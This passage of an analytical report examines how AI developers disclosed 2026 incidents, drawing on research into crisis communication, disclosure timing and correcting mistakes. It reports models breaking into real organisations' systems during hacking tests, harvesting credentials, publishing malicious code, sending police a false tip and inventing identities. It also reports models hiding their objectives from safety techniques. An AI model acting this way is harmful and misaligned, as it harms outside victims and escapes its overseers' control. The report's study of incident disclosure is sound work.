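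Evidence also suggests that readers benefit from specific wording. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured the share of words in companies' risk warnings that were names, places, dates or amounts. Share prices responded more strongly to annual reports with more specific warnings, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. This is a correlation, and companies that write more specifically may differ in other ways. The measure is simple enough for a developer to try on a draft. Corvane's original notice, which used phrases such as "unprecedented autonomy" and "systems outside its test environment", contained no names, dates or amounts.

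### How Anthropic described its incidents to investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its offering document on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). About eight weeks later, it told the public about its first three incidents. It released the public version of the offering document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October.

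*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and saw a person's private information. Readers can learn a good deal from that description about what happened and how severe it was. Mills gave no denominator for the incidents, though Anthropic's July post did.

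Anthropic also avoided Unisys's mistake when it described its safeguards. It wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Investors can tell from "have been" that this has already happened, but not how often or with what result. Elsewhere Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems "could" take harmful actions without human intervention. Investors who read only that sentence might think that no model had yet done so. They would need to read the account of the four models to learn otherwise.

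Mills reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. But according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Both statements can be true, but finding no evidence is less reassuring if Anthropic is getting worse at measuring alignment, so investors need the warning to judge the finding.

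Few of them will have found both without help. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's risk warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Reading them would take nearly four and a half hours at the speed used earlier for data breach notices. The law encourages such length because investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in this document without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Leaving out a risk is therefore more dangerous for the company than burying it.

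Critics found the warnings inadequate for different reasons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic said little about risks to everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had played down the danger and treated problems with its models' behaviour as mostly ordinary business risks. He also complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage that ABC News quoted does begin in the passive, with "Concerns have been raised", so readers don't learn who within Anthropic raised them or whether the company's leaders agree.

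Press summaries could also make the document sound more alarming than the evidence justified. One of the warnings Mills listed as most striking was that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. She did not mention that Anthropic's best-known case took place in a fictional test scenario. An investor who read only her summary might have thought Claude had threatened a real person.

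### Why a serious safety incident may not be material

Records of nearly all AT&T's wireless customers were stolen. The company filed its 2024 report under Item 1.05, yet wrote that the theft had not materially affected its operations and was unlikely to materially affect its finances. That can be true of such a large theft because materiality depends on importance to investors, and most of the harm fell on other people.

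The gap is probably wider for AI developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. An incident that cost it $100 million would have equaled about 0.6% of that. Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion into a real company's database probably cost Anthropic far less, though it could have been serious for that company.

A near miss may cost nothing. When an agent in the AI Security Institute's test invented identities to promote its malicious code, safety researchers learned how far an agent might go to achieve its goal, but an investor estimating next year's profits would have learned very little.

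The SEC's 2023 rule is also limited because it defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event, on or through a company's systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. If a developer's model breaks into somebody else's database, the endangered information is the victim's, so a listed victim might have to report the event under Item 1.05 while the developer might not. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted the definition more easily because OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but it would still have had to be material to require a report.

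There is a good argument that even a minor incident can be material. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, a small chance of an enormous loss can be material, and Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a minor incident revealed that such a catastrophe was more likely than people had thought, a reasonable investor would want to know. Investors may also value Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, which an embarrassing incident could damage even if it cost the company little.

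However, a company's lawyers could reply that investors had already been warned. If investors bought shares after being told that the technology might threaten humanity, one more contained incident may not much change the "total mix" of information they have. By that reasoning, the broader a developer's initial warnings, the fewer later incidents it must report as material. No court appears to have tested this argument on an AI incident.

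Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not lower the threshold for what it must tell investors. That status requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. If Anthropic's models entered another small company's database, securities law might not require an announcement, and the people whose data was in it would have to rely on breach laws or on Anthropic choosing to tell them.

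## How do people judge a company that reports its own failure?

When no law requires a developer to announce a failure, its decision whether to do so depends partly on a guess about how readers will react. Researchers in communication, marketing and economics have studied such reactions in experiments, but most of the experiments measured how much people liked or trusted the company afterwards, not whether they understood what had happened. The results are therefore better evidence about what makes people believe a company than about what helps them reach correct conclusions.

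### Blame for accidents and for preventable failures

Situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Coombs, is the best-known account of how people judge a company after a crisis. According to the theory, the damage to the company's reputation depends mainly on how much responsibility people assign to it. They assign little if the company was a victim, for example because somebody tampered with its products, more if a machine failed without warning, and the most if the company could have prevented the failure. They also judge a company more harshly if it already had a bad reputation or a history of similar crises.

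Coombs advises companies to tell people how to protect themselves first, then match the rest of their response to the blame they face. A company that was a victim can largely stick to the facts, while one that could have prevented the failure should apologise and compensate people.

OpenAI's first statement made the Hugging Face breach look like an accident, but its August documents made it look preventable. If the theory is right, readers who followed the story blamed OpenAI more in August than in July. There appears to be no published poll on this.

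The example also shows a risk in using the theory as a guide to writing disclosures. Coombs (2008) describes crisis management as a way to protect the organisation, its stakeholders and its industry. A company with that aim has a motive to present a preventable failure as an accident, which would mislead readers about the cause. The Institute for Public Relations defines a crisis as a significant threat to an organisation's operations or reputation. By that definition, many AI near misses become crises only when the developer publishes them, so a developer that cares only about its reputation has little reason to publish.

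*Reflections on a meta-analysis*, an essay on a study that pooled research on the theory, acknowledges that the theory has limits and is sometimes not the best guide for companies.

### Stealing thunder

Experiments have often found that people judge a company more kindly when it announces its own bad news than when a journalist or critic exposes it. Communication researchers call announcing the news first **stealing thunder**, and use the same term when trial lawyers reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can. One likely reason for the kinder judgment is that people see an admission as a sign of honesty. Another is that a story is less interesting once the company has told it.

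In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same failure, but half the participants learn of it from the company and half from somebody else, which isolates the effect of who spoke first. But some of these experiments are too small to show when that effect changes. *Should the shady steal thunder?* divided 273 Dutch participants among eight versions of a story to test the effects of timing, earlier reputation and type of crisis. About 34 people read each version, which was enough to detect a fairly large overall effect of timing, but not to show reliably how that effect varied with reputation or type of crisis. Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of stealing thunder (disclosing one's own failure first), so the average size of its effect is uncertain.

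The most important limit for AI developers comes from *Weathering the crisis* (2016), which found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Many readers of AI disclosures believe they are being persuaded. For example, some people called the Hugging Face breach a marketing stunt.

The company's next steps also seem to matter. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) collected written answers from 286 Korean participants, then ran an experiment that varied timing, openness and follow-up actions. It identifies open communication and follow-up as important to the tactic's effect. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and other cultures and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well everywhere, though six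 pairs are too few to show where it works best.

In more recent experiments, people such as doctors and politicians seemed more trustworthy, but not more expert, when they explained how they had discovered their mistake or why they were admitting it, even if they revealed nothing more about the mistake itself. Anthropic, for example, could explain that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search its own records. Such an explanation helps readers understand how the incident came to light, but a dishonest company could gain trust by inventing one.

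The incidents of summer 2026 fit the idea of stealing thunder to different degrees. Anthropic's post of 30 July is the clearest example, because it revealed intrusions that the victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed. OpenAI was the first to announce its own role in the Hugging Face breach, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Reuters, not OpenAI, broke the story of the hijacked German website.

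### When an algorithm makes the mistake

People may judge a company less harshly if they think an algorithm, rather than a person, made the mistake. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested this in eight experiments. In one, 251 adults read about a dangerous fault in the cruise control of Fiat Chrysler cars. Half read that an algorithm had caused it and half that employees had. Those who read that an algorithm was responsible rated the company higher, with an average of 4.59 compared with 4.17. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. In another experiment, 157 people could donate part of their 150-cent payment to charity through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

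Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to participants seeing the algorithm as less able than a person to plan, think and tell right from wrong. Participants therefore held it less responsible for the harm, which made them more lenient towards the company.

The leniency disappeared when the algorithm was more like a person. The table shows the company's average rating in four of the experiments.

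| What changed about the algorithm | Participants | Rating before the change | Rating after the change | Rating if people made the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had a human name, "Charles" | 372 | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| It learned from past data | 310 | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| It judged applicants' personalities instead of their test scores | 400 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| It interacted with customers | 328 | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

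In the personality experiment, a university's algorithm had wrongly marked down Asian American applicants. People judged the university more harshly than if its staff had done the same thing, so using an algorithm can also worsen how people judge an organization.

Naming the algorithm and describing it as one that learns clearly affected opinions of the company, but perhaps for some reason other than making the algorithm seem human. When asked how human the source of the error was, participants rated "Charles" only slightly higher than the unnamed algorithm (4.26 versus 4.15 out of 7). The difference between the learning algorithm and the ordinary one was also too small to be statistically reliable.

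Today's AI models have nearly all the features that removed the leniency. They learn from data, hold conversations and make judgments that nobody can reduce to a formula, and Anthropic's Claude has a human name. AI developers therefore shouldn't expect the public to excuse them because a machine was involved. Describing a model as strong-willed may even increase the blame. If OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused" to shift the blame, as critics suspected, the description could have had the opposite effect. The experiments did not test this directly, since the companies in them mostly used algorithms to make or sell something else, while OpenAI builds and sells the models themselves.

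Srinivasan and Abi also tested what companies should promise after a failure. When an algorithm had caused the Fiat Chrysler fault, people rated the company 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more human supervision. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers to publicise technological supervision and not human supervision. This is poor advice for an incident disclosure. If a developer's main remedy is to have staff watch its tests more closely, readers need to know that to judge whether the remedy is adequate, even if they like the company less for it.

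### From one failure to other systems

An AI incident may also change what people believe about unrelated systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story about Arkansas cutting the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

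The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, both in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and in a sample of 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment with 502 people, those who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly. Teaching people more about AI in general may therefore do little to change the habit.

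Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise because they think algorithms are very similar. When participants were told that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common, the gap almost vanished. It also vanished when they learned that a person would make the final decision in the second state.

This second result can be reconciled with Srinivasan and Abi's finding that a promise of human supervision hurt the company, because the two studies asked different questions. Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of the company that had failed, while Longoni and colleagues asked whether another system would fail. A person could reasonably expect human supervision to prevent errors and still blame a company for not having provided it earlier.

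In another experiment, 299 people read about the same miscalculation of benefits, made by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and estimated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The averages were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The headline "An AI model broke into a company's systems" may therefore lead readers to expect the same from other AI models, while "OpenAI failed to contain its models" may direct their attention to OpenAI. Both headlines would be accurate for the Hugging Face breach, which is another reason to describe the model's conduct and the company's together.

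Readers are sometimes right to generalise from one incident to other systems. Longoni and colleagues thought this was probably unjustified for state benefit systems, because agencies buy or build them separately. Leading AI models have more in common, since their developers use similar training methods and run similar tests. Anthropic was right, for example, to treat OpenAI's incident as a reason to check its own models. Unless a developer can name a relevant difference, such as a test environment with no internet connection, it should not tell readers that its systems differ from the one that failed.

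People may also generalise from one of a model's abilities to the rest. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treat a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of how well an AI system performs overall. This inference is often reasonable with people, because someone who can solve difficult equations can nearly always add, but it is less reliable with AI, which can succeed at tasks that humans find hard and still fail at ones they find easy.

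A single incident can show both a model's weaknesses and its abilities. When Claude Opus 4.7 got into the wrong company's database, it made an error most people would expect to avoid and did something most people could not do. Readers who focus on the error may decide that the model is stupid and therefore harmless, while those who focus on the break-in may decide that it could do almost anything. A developer can discourage both conclusions by describing what the model did well and badly, and by saying that neither is a good guide to its other abilities.

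### What silence means

Most AI developers say nothing about incidents most of the time, so readers have to interpret that silence. Economists have shown that, in theory, buyers will treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose companies have safety grades from 1 to 5, and each knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost. If nobody disclosed a grade, buyers would assume the average, which is 3. Companies with a 4 or 5 would then gain by publishing. Buyers would realise that the silent companies had grades of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average among silent companies would fall to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish, and only those with a 1 would have no reason to.

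Economists call this process **unravelling**. If it worked perfectly, no law would have to force companies to disclose anything, because sceptical readers would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the conditions for unravelling. Disclosure must be free, and readers must know that the company has the information. If disclosure is costly, some companies with fairly good results will stay silent. If readers can't tell whether a company knows its own grade, companies with bad grades can stay silent and be mistaken for ones that don't know theirs. In the paper's own model, when information goes out of date and is costly to prove, companies with fresh information publish it and those with old information stay silent.

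AI developers meet neither condition. Publishing an incident can lead to lawsuits. *How to tell the crisis* notes that organisations often hesitate because they fear social and legal consequences, although crisis advisers recommend quick and full disclosure. Readers also rarely know whether a developer has searched its records. Until late July 2026, Anthropic had published nothing about its three incidents because it had not yet found them.

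Unravelling can also fail because readers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more if the guess was high, while receivers earned more if it was accurate. A sceptical receiver should have treated silence as a sign of a very low number.

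Senders generally revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When a sender withheld a number, many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so those with low numbers were right to think they would benefit from staying silent. Receivers remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback about their guesses.

The public gets very little feedback of this kind about AI. A player in the game can learn the secret number at the end of a round, but someone who assumes that a silent developer has had no incidents may never find out whether that is true. An article on the economics website VoxEU about these experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, they could publish a list of which developers have searched their records, when they last searched, and which have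 not answered.

### A worked example of inference from silence

This example uses invented numbers to show how a careful reader could compare a developer that reports incidents with one that says nothing. Suppose every developer is either safer, averaging one incident per 10,000 test runs, or riskier, averaging one per 1,000. Before hearing from two developers, Ostrel and Varden, a reader thinks each is equally likely to be safer or riskier.

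Ostrel searches the records of 10,000 runs and reports two incidents. A safer developer would expect to find one, and would find exactly two about 18% of the time. A riskier developer would expect to find ten, and would find only two about 0.2% of the time. Two incidents are therefore about 81 times as likely if Ostrel is the safer kind. A reader who began with even odds should now put the chance that Ostrel is the safer kind at nearly 99%, and so should think better of the company than before it reported the incidents.

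This conclusion depends on how well Ostrel searched. If its method detects only half of all incidents, a safer developer would expect to find 0.5 incidents and a riskier one 5. Finding two is about equally likely for either kind, and the chance that Ostrel is the safer kind falls to 47%. Ostrel therefore needs to publish its search method as well as the number of runs. The conclusion also assumes that Ostrel counted honestly and didn't pick out its safest runs.

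Varden says nothing. Suppose that 60% of developers of each kind have searched their records. Safer developers that have searched publish the results 80% of the time, because the results are good, while riskier ones publish only 20% of the time. Developers that haven't searched have nothing to publish. The reader can work out what silence means by imagining 100 developers of each kind:

- Of the 100 safer developers, 60 search and 48 of those publish, so 52 are silent.
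- Of the 100 riskier developers, 60 search and 12 of those publish, so 88 are silent.

Of the 140 silent developers, 52 are the safer kind, so Varden has a 37% chance of being one of them. Its silence counts against it, but is far from proof that it is hiding something.

Other information could change that estimate considerably:

| What the reader knows | Chance that the developer is the safer kind |
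|---|---|
| Nothing yet about either developer | 50% |
| Ostrel found 2 incidents in 10,000 runs with a thorough search | 99% |
| Ostrel found 2 incidents in 10,000 runs, but its search misses half | 47% |
| Varden is silent, and may or may not have searched | 37% |
| Varden is silent, and has searched | 20% |
| Varden is silent, and has not searched | 50% |
| Varden is silent and may or may not have searched, and fear of lawsuits means that safer developers publish only 30% of their searches | 48% |

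A reader who counted announcements would rank the two developers in the wrong order, because Ostrel announced two incidents and Varden announced none. The table also shows why a developer might prefer not to search. If Varden searches, gets a bad result and keeps quiet, readers who know about the search should put the chance that it is the safer kind of developer at 20%, whereas readers who know it never searched should stay at 50%. Journalists and regulators can weaken this incentive by asking developers whether they have searched and treating "no" as a failing.

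In the last row, fear of lawsuits keeps even safe developers silent most of the time. When a developer reports nothing, even a careful reader can therefore do little better than guess whether it is safe.

### Do these findings apply to AI developers?

The studies of algorithms mostly described ordinary errors, such as a miscalculated benefit or a faulty product. Every case in the main experiments by Longoni and colleagues concerned a government service. Paid participants read a short story and answered questions straight away. Outside the laboratory, many people never hear of an incident, as Engagious' sessions showed, and those who do often see only a headline. A developer's careful wording therefore probably affects the general public less than it affects participants in a laboratory.

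Some of the findings should carry over reasonably well. The result about silence came from an abstract game not tied to any product, and people who know little about a company's incidents are in much the same position as the game's receivers. The tendency to generalise from one AI system to another appeared in many settings and samples. It may be weaker for well-known models, because people who use several can see that they differ, but participants in these experiments did not compare named models.

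The finding on stealing thunder is the least likely to carry over to AI developers. Stealing thunder probably works because an admission seems to be against the company's interest. A carmaker gains nothing by announcing that its brakes fail, so people tend to believe it. An AI developer that announces a break-in by its model also reveals that the model is good at hacking, which may attract some customers and investors. Readers who notice this have a sensible reason to discount the admission, even if it is all true.

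A developer can reduce that suspicion by including facts with no promotional value, as OpenAI did in August when it admitted to the missed alarm, and by leaving out charts of the model's test scores. An expensive response, such as pausing training, should also help, because few companies would spend that much on publicity.

AI companies also start with little public trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. Among political groups, Republicans trusted businesses the most, at 35%, but their trust had also fallen the most since 2025.

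Gallup asked about businesses in general, which include banks and shops that use AI as well as the companies that build it. People may trust a developer more or less than these figures suggest. In its 2025 survey, Pew asked about developing AI as well as using it, but didn't name any developers. Neither Gallup nor Pew asked whether people would believe a developer that reported its own failure. To find out, a pollster could show one group a real disclosure from the developer and another group the same facts from an outside investigator, then ask each group what had happened and whether they believed the account.

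## When should a developer speak, and how should it correct itself?

OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after learning of it, and 24 days after a security alarm that its staff had traced to the same kind of test. Both counts are accurate, but readers who hear only one will think OpenAI was quick or slow depending on which one they hear.

### Seven dates to count from

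Hoefer found "at least three different clocks" in the case of the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. A full comparison needs seven dates. The event is when the model does something wrong, and the first internal signal is the earliest warning that could have led staff to the problem. Detection is when staff realise something has gone wrong, and attribution is when they establish which model was responsible. The other three are the dates of the notice to those affected, the first public statement and the full report.

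The table counts the days from each date to the company's first public statement. Anthropic's columns cover the three incidents it announced in July.

| Date counted from | OpenAI | Days to first statement | Anthropic | Days to first statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 8–10 | April onwards | 91–120 from the earliest |
| First internal signal | 27 June | 24 | 23 July, when its search began | 7 |
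| Detection | 19 July | 2 | 24 July | 6 |
| Attribution | 20 July | 1 | 24 July | 6 |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 1 | 27 July | 3 |
| First public statement | 21 July | – | 30 July | – |
| Full report | 26 August | 36 days after it | 9 September | 41 days after it |

OpenAI looks much faster if the count starts at the event or at detection, but Anthropic looks faster if it starts at the first internal signal. The dates are also debatable. Hugging Face's own timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, starts on 9 July, two days before the agents got into its production systems. OpenAI had several early signals that could start the count. It took about eight weeks from late May, when a team noticed agents using the internet without permission, or 16 days from the alert of 5 July, after the outage.

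Headline writers made the same choice, perhaps without noticing. In late July, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried the headline "sources say OpenAI did not notice for a week", where the week starts at the attack. A month later, after OpenAI had published the earlier warnings, IANS Research chose a harsher title, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

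The time from event to detection depends on how well a company monitors its models, and the time from detection to attribution depends on how well it investigates. Only the time from attribution to disclosure shows how willing it was to tell people. Both companies did fairly well by that measure, and their worst failures came earlier. Anthropic went months without noticing what its models had done, and OpenAI's staff noticed warnings but let the tests continue.

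OpenAI deserves less credit for its one-day interval than it might seem, because it could hardly have kept its role quiet for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Anthropic was under no such pressure, but it identified the incidents on a Friday and told the victims on the Monday. The weekend still counts as a delay for a company whose passwords a model has taken.

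### What Anthropic disclosed between July and October

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's statement. On the first day it found tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three cases. In the most damaging case, Opus 4.7 entered a real company's database. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

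In its 30 July post, Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and it wrote that they therefore believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

Five days later AISI reported its own incident, which also mainly involved Mythos 5. Its agents had misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July a security alert flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing, AISI told the software platform GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. Only seven days after the alert, AISI released its first statement together with a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons puts at 35 pages. AISI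 had an easier job than Anthropic because it had 122 runs to read instead of 141,006.

Anthropic changed its account of the cause on 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) still blamed the company's operational security, but it also blamed two faults in the models, which had interpreted evidence to suit their task and had been willing to do harm to complete it. Anthropic did not tell readers that this account replaced its July judgment. The July post still carried the old judgment, and its only marked correction concerned the name of a test.

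Anthropic publicly withdrew the judgment on 9 September, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. Its researchers had since re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until those signs were unambiguous.

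The same post disclosed a fourth case, from January. The AI agents that Anthropic used to search its transcripts in July had missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. In one of those tests, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test set-up prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which also included the break-in that Anthropic later described to investors.

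Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anyone who had quoted July's figure of six affected runs in 141,006 had to revise it, because there were seven affected runs and the first search had not covered everything it was meant to. Anthropic gave the month it found the missed tests but not the day, so readers can't tell whether it already knew about the fourth case on 31 August, when its update mentioned only three.

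Anthropic also used a slower channel, its August risk report, to disclose a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people who rated or wrote conversations for the company. The disclosure came months after the gap had closed. That delay is easier to defend than it would have been for a break-in, because no victim was waiting for a warning.

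On 9 October the company disclosed a more varied set of "unintended" actions. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that other models had exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it found a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and buying things but not submitting forms.

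Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the police first heard about it 81 days later, on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported the story while Anthropic was still planning to publish. Once a developer has told those affected, it no longer controls when the news comes out, so it has only a day or two if it wants the benefit of announcing its own failure first.

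### Speed against accuracy

A fast statement can prompt others to act. If OpenAI had waited for its full report, Anthropic might not have begun its search until late August, five weeks later, and in the meantime it could have gone on running tests that it wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. OpenAI's first statement was incomplete and partly misleading, but Anthropic only needed to learn from it that models had got out of a test and attacked a real company.

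Fast statements also contain more mistakes. Anthropic attributed its error about the cause to its wish to disclose quickly. That explanation is only partly convincing, because AISI published just as quickly but left open the question of what the same model had understood. Anthropic could have left that question open too on 30 July without delaying its disclosure.

A developer can choose between speed and accuracy more easily if it decides separately for each fact. Staff can check dates, model names and the number of affected runs against records within days, and victims need this information at once. Establishing why a model acted as it did may take weeks of experiments, and victims don't need the answer to take precautions such as changing a password. The developer can publish the facts from its records early and list the model's reasons for acting as an open question.

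The developer may still have to withhold some details, such as a flaw that a software maker has not yet fixed, but this is seldom a reason to delay the whole statement.

### Why early mistakes persist

People often keep using a claim after they have read and understood its correction, which psychologists call the **continued influence effect**. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a storage cupboard contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

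Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with about 6,500 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected. Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed. They worked better when they came from the source of the mistake. A developer is therefore the best party to correct its own statement, but waiting makes its correction less effective.

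A general caveat in the first statement does little to help. *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) found that a reminder that news reports are not always properly checked had less effect than a detailed warning about how corrected claims go on influencing people. Anthropic wrote that its July post "reflects our current understanding", which is closer to the general reminder. "We don't yet know whether the models understood that these systems were real" would have told readers which conclusion to treat as tentative.

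Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that corrections worked better when they repeated the original claim. Companies sometimes leave the mistake out of a correction for fear of spreading it. On 3 August, Anthropic announced that it had corrected the name of a test but did not give the wrong name, so readers of that note could not tell what to stop believing. On 10 September, it gave both the wrong figure for how long the malicious code stayed online (about 90 minutes) and the correct one (under an hour).

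These experiments mostly used short invented stories, with the correction following soon after. People who read about a real incident may see the correction weeks later or never, so the problem could be worse outside the laboratory.

### Microsoft's six-month correction

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof of identity and read email at 22 organisations. The US commerce secretary was among the victims. On 6 September Microsoft said the most probable explanation of the theft was that the key had ended up in a file saved when a system crashed in 2021, and that the hackers had later obtained that file. Microsoft also said it had fixed the faults involved.

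The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, was investigating the intrusion. In November Microsoft admitted to the Board that its post was inaccurate, because it had found no crash file containing the key. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Board criticised the delay and noted that Microsoft corrected the post only after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

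Microsoft's first mistake was forgivable, since it had presented the explanation as probable. Its silence after November was much worse. For four months, customers could still read that Microsoft had probably found and fixed the way the key was stolen, although Microsoft knew it had not found it. The correction was also the least effective kind, because Microsoft had no other explanation to offer. A company in that position should say plainly that it has no explanation: "We no longer think the key came from a crash file, and we don't know how the hackers got it."

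Anthropic compares fairly well. It withdrew and replaced its account of the cause after 41 days, apparently without being forced to.

### Announcements on busy days

A company that can choose when to disclose an incident may pick a day when few people are paying attention. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found that companies listed in the United States tended to announce data breaches on days with a lot of other news, and that share prices reacted less on those days. We can't infer any one company's motive from this pattern, since some announcements will fall on busy days by chance.

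Anthropic told the police on Wednesday and the State Department on Thursday, then published its October report on Friday. Waiting until Monday would have meant a longer delay, but Friday is a traditional day for releasing bad news, so the timing could look like an attempt to avoid attention. Developers can best guard against this suspicion by setting publication dates before anyone knows what else will be in the news.

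### A staged schedule

Staged disclosure suits facts that become reliable at different speeds. The developer publishes a short early statement, then dated updates, then a full report. The deadlines in the schedule below are based mostly on what developers and testers managed in the summer of 2026.

| Stage | When | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to those affected | Within 24 hours of identifying them, weekends included | What the model reached, when, and what to do now |
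| First public statement | Within a week of detection; at once if others need to protect themselves | Known dates, models involved, runs affected and runs searched, open questions, date of the next update |
| Updates | Every two weeks, on dates announced in advance | New findings, with the date on which the company learned each one; "nothing new" if that is the case |
| Full report | About six weeks after the first statement | Causes, earlier warnings, all seven dates, and every change since the first statement |
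| Corrections | Within two working days of confirming a mistake | The old claim, the new one and the reason, at the top of the original page |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models to the attack, so giving notice within 24 hours is feasible. Anthropic and AISI both published within a week of detection, and OpenAI and Anthropic needed five to six weeks for their fuller reports. Updating every two weeks is stricter than the EU's voluntary code, which allows four weeks between reports to the authorities. These figures show only what is practical, and a developer with thousands of cases to review might reasonably need longer for its full report.

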